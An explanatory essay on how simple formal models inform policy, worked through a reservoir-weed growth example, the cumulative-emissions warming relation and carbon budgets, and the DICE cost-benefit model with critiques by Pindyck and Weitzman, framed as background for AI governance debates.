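# The role of simple formal models in decisions about AI governance

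## What is a simple formal model, and what can it do for a policy decision?

A formal model is a set of explicit equations or rules that turns stated assumptions into conclusions. A simple (or stylized) model has few variables and leaves out most detail so that a reader can trace how it reaches its answer. Governments have used such models for decades, most visibly in climate policy and in the response to COVID-19. People who debate AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for building and using AI, now cite them too. Some multiply a series of guesses to get a probability of catastrophe. Others set a legal threshold at some amount of computation, or write a growth equation for AI that improves AI.

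Some of these models deserve more attention from decision-makers than others. The reasons are easier to see in an example unrelated to AI.

### A weed in a reservoir

Suppose a water weed covers 10 hectares of a town's reservoir. At 640 hectares it will block the intake and the town will lose its water supply. A contractor would finish clearing the weed ten weeks after the town council ordered the work. How long can the council wait before ordering it?

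The simplest model has the weed doubling at a fixed interval. If x₀ is the cover today and d the doubling time in weeks, the cover after t weeks is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

and the time to reach a limit L is

T = d × log₂(L/x₀).

The weed has to double six times to grow from 10 hectares to 640. With a doubling time of three weeks, it reaches the intake in week 18, so the council has until week 8 to place the order. The numbers that go into the model (d, x₀ and L) are its parameters. Its structure is the equation, which here amounts to the claim that each hectare of weed produces new weed at the same rate no matter how many hectares there already are.

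Now suppose a botanist can only estimate the doubling time as "between two and four weeks". The weed then arrives somewhere between week 12 and week 24, and the last safe date for the order falls somewhere between week 2 and week 14. This is parameter uncertainty, which here means that the council accepts the equation but doesn't know the right value of a number in it. If an official took the middle value and announced that the intake would fail on day 126, the arithmetic would be correct, but the announcement would mislead the town because nobody knows the doubling time well enough to name a day. Stating a result more exactly than the available knowledge allows is called false precision. Saltelli, in *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, calls it the "sin of excess precision" and thinks modellers commit it often, partly because they fear that admitting uncertainty will damage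 their credibility.

Finding the range from week 12 to week 24 is what Saltelli would call an uncertainty analysis, which measures the spread in the output that comes from the spread in the inputs. A sensitivity analysis also measures how much of that spread each input causes. If the true cover today is 12 hectares, 20 percent more than the council thought, the weed arrives less than a week early. If the doubling time is 20 percent shorter than the council thought, it arrives three and a half weeks early. The doubling time matters more because T is proportional to d but depends only on the logarithm of x₀. So the council should next measure the growth rate more precisely. A second survey in two weeks would find 20 hectares if the weed doubles every two weeks and 14 if it doubles every four. The survey can't come later because week 2 is the last safe date in the fast case.

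### When the equation is in doubt

Everything so far supposes that the weed goes on doubling. Real weeds run out of light, nutrients and shallow water. The usual equation for growth that levels off is the logistic, which the ecologist Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, writes as

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K.

Here r is the intrinsic rate of increase (0.23 per week for a three-week doubling time) and K is the carrying capacity, the level at which growth stops. While x is small, (K − x)/K is close to one and the weed grows almost exponentially. As x nears K, that factor shrinks toward zero.

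| Growth law | Doubling time at low cover | Weed reaches the intake | Last safe week to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 weeks | week 12 | week 2 |
| Exponential | 3 weeks | week 18 | week 8 |
| Exponential | 4 weeks | week 24 | week 14 |
| Levels off at 1,000 hectares | 3 weeks | about week 22 | about week 12 |
| Levels off at 700 hectares | 3 weeks | about week 29 | about week 19 |
| Levels off at 600 hectares | 3 weeks | never | no order needed |

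Uncertainty about which equation is right is called structural uncertainty. The last row shows why it is worse than uncertainty about the doubling time, since changing the equation can remove the date altogether instead of just moving it. Early measurements won't show which equation is right. In week 8, when the order is due, the exponential curve is at about 63 hectares and the curve with a ceiling of 600 is at about 58, a gap that a survey with a ten percent error could easily miss. The exponential equation can still be useful. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, calls it very unrealistic as a general account of population growth, but notes that bacteriologists can use it to tell species apart because they apply it only to the early phase in which it holds.

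A council that can't tell which of the two curves is right can still decide. Suppose clearing the weed costs $200,000 and losing the water supply costs $3 million. If clearing works, it is worth the money whenever the chance of the weed reaching the intake is above one in fifteen, or about 7 percent. A councillor who is 90 percent sure that the weed will level off in time should still vote to clear it. If clearing cost $2 million, the break-even chance would be two in three, and the decision would depend on which growth law the council thought more likely.

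Each row of the table is a scenario, which states what would follow if certain conditions held, whereas a forecast states what its author expects to happen. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" but as a view of what developments and actions would imply. This distinction is easily lost when people repeat a result. For example, the headline "Weed to reach intake in week 18" would turn the second row into a forecast by leaving out its conditions.

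### What a simple model gives up

The reservoir is an ecosystem, and Levins thought it hopeless to model ecosystems faithfully. A one-to-one model might take 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if the equations were solved, the answer would be a long expression of sums and products with no meaning for a human reader.

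So modellers simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision together. Fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured one stock closely and got testable numbers for that stock. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey, left out things like time lags, and hoped the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. He assumed only that a curve rises, falls or bends a certain way, and drew conclusions such as "more here than there". In the reservoir example, the doubling equation is general and precise but unrealistic. "Growth slows as the weed runs out of room" is general and realistic, but it doesn't give a date, which was all the council wanted.

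Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that a modeller can sometimes improve a model on all three counts by adding a variable. Levins granted this in his reply. A poor model can improve in every way, but once a model is good, gaining more of one virtue means giving up some of another. This is a modest thesis, and Levins himself says it had seemed to him obvious to the point of triviality. It is still useful to ask which of the three the builders of any model used in a policy argument gave up, and whether that is the one the decision needs.

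It is harder to tell whether a result comes from a model's central assumption or from a simplification made for convenience. Levins proposed studying the same question with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways, and trusting what they agree on: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He applied this method to the proposition that uncertain environments favour species with broad niches. Three models supported it: a graphical model with two habitats, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model with explicit genetics.

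His example of a result that fails is more instructive. The logistic equation implies that fast-growing species have smaller populations on average, because a high r speeds up both the crash when numbers exceed K and the recovery when they fall short. Adding one term, −px, for animals that predators take can reverse the conclusion. (The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.) Anyone who had based a harvesting policy on the first result would have been relying on an equation that left out predation to keep the algebra short. The models also need to be independent, because ten models whose builders all borrowed the same growth equation will tend to agree, and their agreement is worth little more than one model's answer.

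### Seven jobs, and the evidence each one needs

*Why Model?* (Epstein 2008) lists sixteen uses for models besides forecasting, from guiding data collection to training practitioners. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using an implicit model, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency, so the only choice is whether to write the model down. For policy, the seven most important uses are exposing assumptions, checking an argument for consistency, showing that an outcome is possible, bounding a quantity, finding which unknown the decision depends on, forecasting, and supplying the number in a rule.

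A councillor might say that the weed needed a year to cover 10 hectares, so the town has sixty years before it covers 640. That is a model, and writing it down exposes the assumption that weed spreads by the same area every year. The doubling model fits the same history just as well, because weed that doubles every three weeks and covers 10 hectares now would have covered less than a square metre a year ago. A model needs no data to expose an assumption in this way, but it does have to state fairly what the councillor believes.

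Checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent requires only correct arithmetic. Suppose a second councillor accepts the three-week doubling time but thinks the order can wait until week 12. The contractor would then finish in week 22, four weeks after the intake fails. The councillor's two beliefs are inconsistent, however fast the weed actually grows.

A model can also show that something is possible. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling moved counters representing households around a grid. He found that even if households would happily live as a local minority, so long as about a third of their neighbours were like them, they could still end up in sharply segregated districts. This showed that segregation could arise without strong prejudice, but not whether strong prejudice had caused it in any actual city. Levins thinks quite simple models are suited to showing that a common-sense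 expectation may fail. One worked case is enough for this, provided its assumptions aren't absurd, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is.

To bound a quantity, a model requires assumptions that err in a known direction. If the weed always takes at least two weeks to double, and crowding can only slow it down, it cannot reach the intake before week 12. This bound is sound even though the model behind it is unrealistic. But it fails if a warm spring could push the doubling time below two weeks, so the evidence has to be about the fastest possible growth rather than typical growth.

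The survey and the break-even calculation above were both ways to find which unknown determines the decision. Epstein counts this among the main advantages of explicit models, since they let people vary the parameters across wide ranges and look for thresholds, which nobody can do in their head. The ranges have to be wide enough to include the true values. The equations have to be varied too, because a council that varied only the doubling time would not have learned that the ceiling mattered.

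Forecasting requires much more, namely a record of forecasts that came true, and a good explanation can't replace that record. As Epstein notes, plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't let anyone predict the time and place of the next one. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where forecasters can repeatedly check themselves against outcomes, from "climate-like" tasks, where they can't. A botanist with records from forty infested reservoirs has a weather-like task. If the weed is the first of its kind, the task is climate-like, and the botanist has to rely on judgment about how far to trust the equation.

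The most demanding use of a model is to set the number in a rule. Suppose the council orders its staff to call the contractor whenever weed cover passes 60 hectares. If the weed doubles every three weeks, the rule works and leaves just over ten weeks to act. If it doubles every two weeks, the rule leaves less than seven, and the town loses its water even though everyone followed the rule. The 60-hectare threshold depends on an assumed doubling time, but the staff who apply the rule will not see that assumption. The quantity the rule measures also has to track the harm in cases that nobody modelled, and officials have to be able to measure it. It has to be hard to manipulate, too, because some people will have a reason to try, such as a reservoir manager who mows the visible edges the week before the survey.

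The same equations can therefore be good enough for one use but not another, and some regulators have built their procedures around this. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Training Module on the Evaluation of Best Modeling Practices* defines model evaluation as finding out whether a model's results are good enough "to inform a decision". Drug regulators have a more specific framework in the international *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development*, which the European Medicines Agency's committee for human medicines gave final approval in January 2026. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the framework covers the question at hand, the context of use, the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision.

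Epstein expects models to "discipline the dialogue" about policy and make judgment better considered rather than replace it. This is a claim about people as much as about equations, and it can be tested against the record of how models compare with unaided judgment.

Three kinds of model are relevant to AI policy. Risk models break a catastrophe into steps, assign each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Compute models estimate how capable or dangerous an AI system may be from the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. Lawmakers attach duties to systems above a FLOP cutoff. Takeoff models use growth equations to describe the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts.

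## How did a one-line relation between emissions and warming come to shape climate targets?

One of the most influential models in climate policy makes warming proportional to all the carbon dioxide (CO2) that people have ever emitted:

ΔT = k × E

Here ΔT is the warming that CO2 has caused since the nineteenth century, E is total emissions to date, and k is the slope. According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 2021, k is about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, so this one-parameter equation gives 1.08°C of warming, close to the IPCC's estimate of 1.07°C for human-caused warming up to the 2010s. The match is partly luck, since the IPCC's estimate is a ten-year average and also includes warming from methane and cooling from aerosols (fine particles, many of which reflect sunlight).

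### The two papers of 2009

Climate targets used to specify the level at which CO2 in the air should stabilize, but it was hard to predict with much confidence how much warming a given level would eventually cause. Allen, Frame and colleagues (2009), in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, looked for a quantity that predicted warming more precisely. They ran simple models of the climate and carbon cycle through a wide range of emission pathways, using observations and the projections of larger models as constraints. They found that peak warming depended on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing or peak annual rate. A trillion tonnes of carbon (3.67 trillion tonnes of CO2) would most likely cause 2°C of peak warming, with a 5–95 percent range of 1.3 to 3.9°C. People had already emitted about half that amount.

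In a companion paper in the same issue of *Nature*, *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009) estimated how much CO2 the world could emit between 2000 and 2049 and still have a decent chance of staying below 2°C. They varied 82 of the more than 400 parameters in a mid-sized climate model called MAGICC, and weighted the settings by how well they reproduced past temperatures, ocean heat and estimates of the heating from each pollutant. Then they ran the model with 600 of these settings on nearly a thousand emission pathways. The chance of passing 2°C was 25 percent with emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes, and 50 percent with 1,440 billion. When they used other published estimates of how sensitive the climate is, the 25 percent figure ranged from 10 to 42 percent.

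They also checked which quantity was worth targeting. Total emissions to 2050 predicted the risk well, but emissions in 2020 alone were a less reliable predictor because pathways that matched in that year could diverge widely afterwards.

The agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they shared several authors and Allen and colleagues used MAGICC for part of their analysis. Levins's warning about models that borrow from one another applies here, and the better evidence came from other sources.

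### Why the line is nearly straight

CO2 traps heat in proportion to the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra tonne adds a little less heating than the one before. Raising the concentration by half from its pre-industrial level of about 278 parts per million takes it to 417, a rise of 139. Adding the same amount of heating again would require a rise of 209, to about 626. On its own, this effect would make the line relating warming to emissions bend downward.

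But the ocean also gets worse at absorbing carbon and heat as emissions accumulate. More of each new tonne stays in the air and more of the heat stays near the surface, which bends the line upward. The studies that the IPCC reviewed all attribute the steady slope to these two effects offsetting each other. The timing of emissions matters little for a related reason. After CO2 is emitted, the ocean gradually removes part of it from the air, which cools the surface, but the ocean also gradually warms, which lets the surface get warmer. Heat and carbon travel into the deep ocean at similar speeds, so the cooling and warming roughly cancel.

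The historical record alone could not have established this relation. *Origins and implications of the relationship between warming and cumulative carbon emissions*, a 2014 conference abstract, points out that a linear system gives a straight line between total emissions and warming whenever emissions grow exponentially. If emissions grow as e^(gt), total emissions and warming both end up growing as e^(gt), so their ratio stays constant whatever the physics. Emissions grew roughly like that for most of the industrial era. Testing whether the line stays straight when emissions fall requires models that represent the ocean and the land in detail, and the evidence from these models is good. *The oceanic origin of path-independent carbon budgets* (MacDougall, 2017) reports that virtually all Earth system models, the most detailed kind, show a near-proportional relation that doesn't depend on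 the emissions pathway.

The relation has limits. The IPCC considers warming per tonne of CO2 roughly constant up to at least 7,300 billion tonnes of total emissions, nearly three times what people have emitted so far. At very high and very low annual emission rates, it expects warming to depend on when the CO2 is emitted as well as on the total. Thawing permafrost could also make the relation nonlinear if it released enough carbon. The relation does not work for methane, which breaks down within decades, so its warming follows the annual rate of emissions more closely than the total.

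### Working out a carbon budget

If warming depends on total emissions, a temperature limit implies a limit on the total. What is left of it is the remaining carbon budget:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other pollutants) / k − emissions since the warming was measured

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, repeat this calculation every year. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and they expect other pollutants to add 0.10°C. For a limit of 1.5°C that leaves 0.16°C, and dividing by 0.45°C per trillion tonnes of CO2 gives about 356 billion tonnes. That budget starts from the middle of the decade, so they subtract the 213 billion tonnes emitted in its second half, plus 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. This leaves about 136 billion tonnes, though their published figure is 130 billion, presumably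 because they didn't round the inputs. At 42 billion tonnes a year, the remaining budget lasts a little over three years from the start of 2026.

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (November 2026) put the budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, adds the project's figures for higher warming limits.

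| Limit | IPCC, from 2020 | Forster and colleagues, from 2026 | Their range for an uncertain slope | Global Carbon Project, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 500 | 130 | 30 to 340 | 150 |
| 1.7°C | 850 | 500 | 300 to 930 | 510 |
| 2.0°C | 1,350 | 1,050 | 690 to 1,800 | 1,035 |

(Billions of tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of staying below the limit. The ranges run from an 83 percent chance to a 17 percent chance.)

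The remaining budget for 1.5°C is now smaller than the uncertainty in it. Using the ends of the IPCC's range for k in the sum above gives budgets of about 34 billion and 373 billion tonnes. The estimate of present warming matters even more. An error of 0.1°C in that estimate changes the result by about 220 billion tonnes, more than the whole budget, and Forster and colleagues give a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C around their estimate of 1.24°C. The same error would change the budget for 2°C by only about a fifth. Uncertainty this large can explain why the November estimate for 1.5°C is higher than the one for January, even though the world emitted most of another 43 billion tonnes in between. Saying that the world has "three years left" is therefore falsely precise, like the town official's day 126.

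The remaining carbon budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes between the IPCC's 2021 estimate and the 2026 one, but emissions account for only 250 billion of that. Most of the rest comes from a revised estimate of how much warming aerosols have been masking. People will experience that warming as air pollution falls.

### Why emissions have to reach net zero

The relation has a second consequence, and it holds up much better than the budget. If warming is k times total emissions, then the rate of warming is k times annual emissions:

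dT/dt = k × e

where e is emissions per year. At 42 billion tonnes a year, CO2 adds about 0.19°C per decade. In 2008 the leaders of the G8 countries envisaged halving global emissions by 2050. Halving CO2 emissions would slow the warming to a little over 0.09°C per decade, and it would then continue at that rate for as long as the emissions did. Warming from CO2 stops only when e is zero, or when people remove as much CO2 as they emit, which is what "net zero" means.

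Emissions have to reach zero for warming to stop, whatever the value of k. If the estimate of k is 40 percent too high or too low, the world will warm less or more than expected before then. Better measurements of k can't overturn the need to reach zero, so governments had no reason to wait for them.

A mistake in the relation's structure could overturn the conclusion that emissions must reach net zero for warming to stop, for instance if the world kept warming for decades after emissions ended. The IPCC allows for this with an uncertainty of 420 billion tonnes of CO2 either way, equivalent to about 0.19°C. That matters a lot when calculating a 1.5°C budget, but it doesn't make it plausible that warming would stop while the world kept emitting at some lower rate.

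The relation provides the same kind of consistency check as the reservoir example. A government can't stop warming if it plans to burn some coal forever with nothing to offset it. The relation could be used this way because it had a physical explanation, much more detailed models reproduced it, and the conclusion didn't depend on an exact number. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments aimed to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and national net-zero dates followed. The agreement went further than the relation requires, since its balance covers all greenhouse gases and the argument above covers only CO2.

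### How modelled pathways stayed inside the budget

The relation gives a limit on total emissions but no plan for staying within it. To plan, governments relied on integrated assessment models, which combine a model of the economy with a model of a physical system such as the climate. Some of these, such as DICE, weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The models used for most of the IPCC's pathways take a temperature limit or an emissions budget as given and typically find the cheapest mix of energy and land use that meets it.

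If emissions fell in a straight line from 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2026 to zero in 2050, the world would emit about 500 billion tonnes over that period, some 370 billion more than the budget for 1.5°C. Getting back under the limit by 2100 would mean removing about 7.5 billion tonnes every year for fifty years. The only way to avoid these removals is to cut emissions faster, and a straight-line decline that kept within the budget would reach zero in about six years.

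Many of the models relied on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage to remove CO2. Farmers grow crops or trees, which take CO2 out of the air. Power plants burn them, capture the CO2 and pump it underground. In the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the pathways with little or no overshoot removed between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 by all methods over the century. Bioenergy with capture removed up to 8 billion tonnes in 2050 and up to 16 billion in 2100, although some pathways used none.

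Nobody has built anything close to this. The Global Carbon Project estimates that novel removal methods, meaning all except conventional ones such as planting forests, now offset less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions a year, or about 2 million tonnes. The top of the 2050 range is more than 3,000 times that amount.

The models relied on late removal partly because they discount future costs. At 5 percent a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne in sixty years counts as about $11 today, less than the cost per tonne of most cuts available now.

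Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters attacked this reliance on future carbon removal in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). If governments cut emissions less now because they expect removal later, and removal then doesn't work at that scale, nobody can go back and make the cuts. They regarded this as a gamble in which the people with most to lose had done least to cause the problem. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the politics of climate science, were more concerned with how removal had entered the negotiations. They argued that the pathways made a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy before the public had debated whether it was feasible or wanted.

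Modellers usually reply that they describe conditions and don't recommend them. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, has compared researchers to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. On this view, a pathway full of bioenergy is just one way to stay below the limit, if the world wants to and if the model's assumptions about cost and speed hold.

That description of a pathway is fair, but people use pathways differently in practice. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a meeting at which specialists debated this use. Gaurav Gharde said that relying on carbon removal deferred action and fed conflicts over land in the global South. Rachel Warren defended the models as essential when people use them transparently. One example from the discussion was Britain's tree-planting targets.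 Officials had treated modelled pathways as instructions and derived the targets from them, and the targets then clashed with conservation priorities and local consent.

The mapmaker comparison also hides how much the modellers' own assumptions affect the results. Modellers decide which technologies exist, what each will cost and how fast it can grow, and these choices largely determine whether a model selects bioenergy with carbon capture. In interviews for *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary* (Marisa Beck, 2017), developers of integrated assessment models acknowledged that many things besides theory and data shaped their choices, and that some were partly value judgments. Beck still found the models "useful, albeit imperfect", provided that modellers are open about such assumptions and present the results as conditional on them.

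The pathway shows that 1.5°C is achievable only if its assumptions hold, including that an industry can grow 3,000-fold in a quarter of a century. A reader who doubts that growth would conclude that the target is probably out of reach unless emissions fall much faster than governments plan. Negotiators who wanted to keep the target without the faster cuts had an obvious reason to accept the assumptions.

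In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Returning below the limit now depends on the linear relation between emissions and warming also holding in reverse, so that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide undoes the warming from emitting one. Forster and colleagues think this is probably about right for a small overshoot, but in some models it holds less well for a large one.

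## Why do cost-benefit models of climate change give such different answers?

Governments negotiated the temperature limits in the Paris Agreement, while economists build cost-benefit models to work out what the limit should be. The best known is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. Nordhaus won the Nobel Prize in economics for work built around DICE on 8 October 2018, the same day the IPCC published its special report on holding warming to 1.5°C. The best path in DICE at the time led to 3.5°C by 2100. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) got answers of 2°C and below from the same model by changing its inputs.

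### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, print the numbers in the latest version, DICE-2023, next to its equations. The calculation moves forward in five-year steps. World output, before any climate costs, depends on capital K, labour L and productivity A:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Producing this output (Y) emits CO2. In 2020 industry emitted 0.291 tonnes for every $1,000 of output, and the model assumes that this figure (σ) falls by 1.5 percent a year at first, even without climate policy. If governments cut a share μ of emissions, industry emits σ × Y × (1 − μ). The model adds emissions from land use and other greenhouse gases. A few more equations calculate how emissions change the amount of CO2 in the air and how much warming results. In the model, doubling CO2 eventually causes 3°C of warming.

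Warming reduces output. The share lost is

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

where T is warming since 1765. Out of every $100 of output, the world loses $3.12 at 3°C and about $12.50 at 6°C. Cutting emissions uses up output too. In 2020 the share was

Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6

so halving emissions would have cost $1.80 out of every $100 and ending them $10.90. Barrage and Nordhaus expect the cost of ending them to fall to $2.70 by 2100.

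People consume part of what is left, (1 − Ω)(1 − Λ)Y, and invest the rest in capital for later periods. A computer then searches for the path of emission cuts and investment that makes total welfare as large as possible. Welfare here is the sum of what everyone's consumption is worth to them, with a lower weight on later generations. On the best path, avoiding one more tonne of CO2 would cost as much as the harm that the tonne would do, valued in today's money. That value is the social cost of carbon. (GATE, a 2025 model of AI and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, follows the same pattern.)

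### What future damage is worth today

A tonne of CO2 emitted now does most of its harm decades or centuries later. To compare that harm with the cost of acting now, economists shrink it by a discount rate r for each year of delay:

r = ρ + ηg

The first term, ρ, is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less just because they live later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If our descendants consume twice as much as we do, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

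Nicholas Stern, an economist who reviewed climate policy for the British government in 2006, thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight because of when they were born. He set ρ at 0.1 percent rather than zero only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. In 2008, Nordhaus instead chose inputs that matched the returns people earn in markets.

| | ρ | η | g | r | $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth |
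|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2008 | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The same damage has a present value 53 times as high with Stern's inputs. Only about a third of the gap between the two discount rates comes from ρ, the rate at which future welfare is discounted just for being in the future, although most of the ethical argument is about that term. The rest comes from different assumptions about how rich future generations will be and how much that should matter.

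The case for the market rate is that $4,700 invested at 5.5 percent would grow to $1 million in a century, so it would be wasteful to spend more than that today to prevent $1 million of damage a century from now. This argument holds only if somebody makes the investment, nobody spends it for a hundred years, and the people who suffer the damage receive the money. But a rate near zero can require people today to save a great deal for descendants who will probably be richer than they are.

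More data could improve the estimate of g but can't settle ρ, or the part of η that expresses how much inequality between generations matters. Hänsel and colleagues used a survey of 173 experts, whose median answers were 0.5 percent for ρ and 1 for η. If consumption grows at 2 percent, that gives a discount rate of 2.5 percent, and the $1 million of damage is worth about $85,000.

The social cost of carbon rises as the discount rate falls. In the journal version of their paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) calculated it for 2020 emissions at five constant discount rates. Their estimates included $32 a tonne at 5 percent, $87 at 3 percent and $485 at 1 percent.

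### How new inputs moved the best path

Hänsel and colleagues kept the structure of DICE and updated it one part at a time.

| Version of DICE | Warming in 2100 on the best path |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus's version | 3.5°C |
| With a newer climate module | just below 3°C |
| And damage of 6.7% of output at 3°C, up from 2.1% | 2.2°C |
| And experts' discounting (median of the 173 resulting paths) | 2.0°C |
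| Or experts' discounting (median answer for ρ and for η) | 1.7°C |

The half-degree change from the climate module corrected an error. Nordhaus had represented the carbon cycle with linear equations fitted to very high emissions. Oceans and plants absorb a larger share of CO2 when people emit less, so these equations overestimated how much CO2 would stay in the air under a low temperature target. They were reasonably accurate near Nordhaus's result of 3.5°C but inaccurate near the lower targets he rejected.

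The higher damage figure came from a newer review of the literature. The review behind the old figure had counted related studies as if they were independent. In an article for general readers, Hänsel and colleagues distinguish corrections, such as the one to the carbon cycle, from ethical choices, such as the discount rate. According to them, Nordhaus agreed that the new damage function lowers the optimal temperature by about 1°C.

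Nordhaus has since moved closer to the Paris targets. DICE-2023 uses a new carbon cycle, estimates damage at 3.1 percent of output at 3°C, and lowers the average discount rate up to 2100 from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. Warming on its optimal path reaches 2.6°C in 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies. With a discount rate of 2 percent, or with damage about three times as high, limiting warming to 2°C also passes the cost-benefit test. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* (2021) reports optimal temperatures from 1.1 to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions. This range includes both the Paris targets and the 3.5°C result that seemed to contradict them.

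### Pindyck's case against the models

Stern's analysis implied a social cost of carbon above $200 a tonne, and Nordhaus's implied about $20 or less. Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks results like these show that the models are "close to useless" for policy. He argues in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that either economist would have reached roughly the other's answer with the other's inputs. A modeller can therefore choose inputs that support strict or lax policy, and the result will still look scientific.

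Pindyck also argues that modellers make up their damage functions. No economic theory says that damage should rise with the square of warming, and the available data cover only small changes in temperature over short periods, so they don't show what would happen in the decades after 5°C of warming. Nordhaus had supported his figures with an IPCC estimate that 4°C of warming would cost 1 to 5 percent of output, but the IPCC got that estimate by surveying models like his.

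Even the assumption that warming reduces the level of output, rather than its growth rate, is doubtful. Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries over 50 years that found that higher temperatures reduced growth rates. The difference matters because growth compounds. If warming lowered growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, output after a century would be 18 percent lower than it would have been without warming.

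DICE-2023 is more open to this criticism than its four-digit coefficient suggests. In the model, 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.1 percent. Published damage estimates account for 1.6 percentage points of that loss, and one study of climate tipping points adds 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus added the remaining half point on their own judgment, to cover effects the literature leaves out. They also put what they call a "warning label" on the equation for warming above 4°C.

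Pindyck's third criticism is that a damage function fitted to small losses at 1 to 4°C of warming can't help anyone judge the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss of welfare. He thinks this chance is the main reason for strict climate policy.

Modellers often respond to uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, run the model thousands of times with values drawn at random, and report the spread of results. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) argues that nobody knows the right distributions either, and that even distributions with the same mean and variance can give very different answers.

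The simulations also don't help with structural uncertainty, where the equation itself is in doubt, as in the reservoir example. If damage rises with the cube of warming instead of the square, a curve that matches DICE-2023 at 3°C gives less damage at 2°C (0.9 percent of output instead of 1.4) and twice as much at 6°C (25 percent instead of 12.5). Drawing different coefficients for the squared equation can't reproduce this, because any coefficient that doubles the damage at 6°C also doubles it at 2°C.

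Pindyck would replace the models with a much smaller one. Experts would list a few catastrophic outcomes and give each a probability. Pindyck's illustration assumes that in 50 years there is a 20 percent chance of losing 10 percent of GDP, a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent and a 5 percent chance of losing half. The expected loss is 7.5 percent of GDP. The experts would then estimate how far emissions must fall to avoid these outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided loss by the total emissions cut gives a rough social cost of carbon.

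Anyone can follow this calculation and see which guess they disagree with, but it has no more evidence behind it. The probabilities are opinions, and experts who can't agree on damage at 5°C seem unlikely to agree on the emissions cut that would rule out a catastrophe. Pindyck acknowledges that the discount rate still matters a lot. A loss 50 years from now counts about seven times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

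### Weitzman and the fat tail

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the chance of catastrophe could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. His argument starts from climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C, but warming also puts more water vapour in the air, for example, which traps more heat. If f is the total strength of the feedbacks, the sensitivity is

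λ = 1.2 / (1 − f)

Sensitivity is 3°C when f is 0.6, but 2°C when f is 0.4 and 6°C when f is 0.8. Evenly spread uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore produces a long tail of possible high temperatures. Statisticians call a tail "fat" when its probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman combined a fat tail with the usual assumption about the value of money. When η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. If each further halving is only a third as likely as the one before, it adds more to the expected value of a saved dollar than the previous halving did, and the sum grows without limit. In the model, society should then give up almost anything to reduce the risk. If each further halving were a tenth as likely, the sum would be finite. We have no record of such disasters to show which case applies.

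Pindyck agrees that catastrophe should drive policy but has shown that a fat tail doesn't by itself make cutting emissions very valuable. The value of cutting emissions is infinite only if the value of an extra dollar also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the modeller caps the value of a dollar, the answer is finite and depends on the level of the cap.

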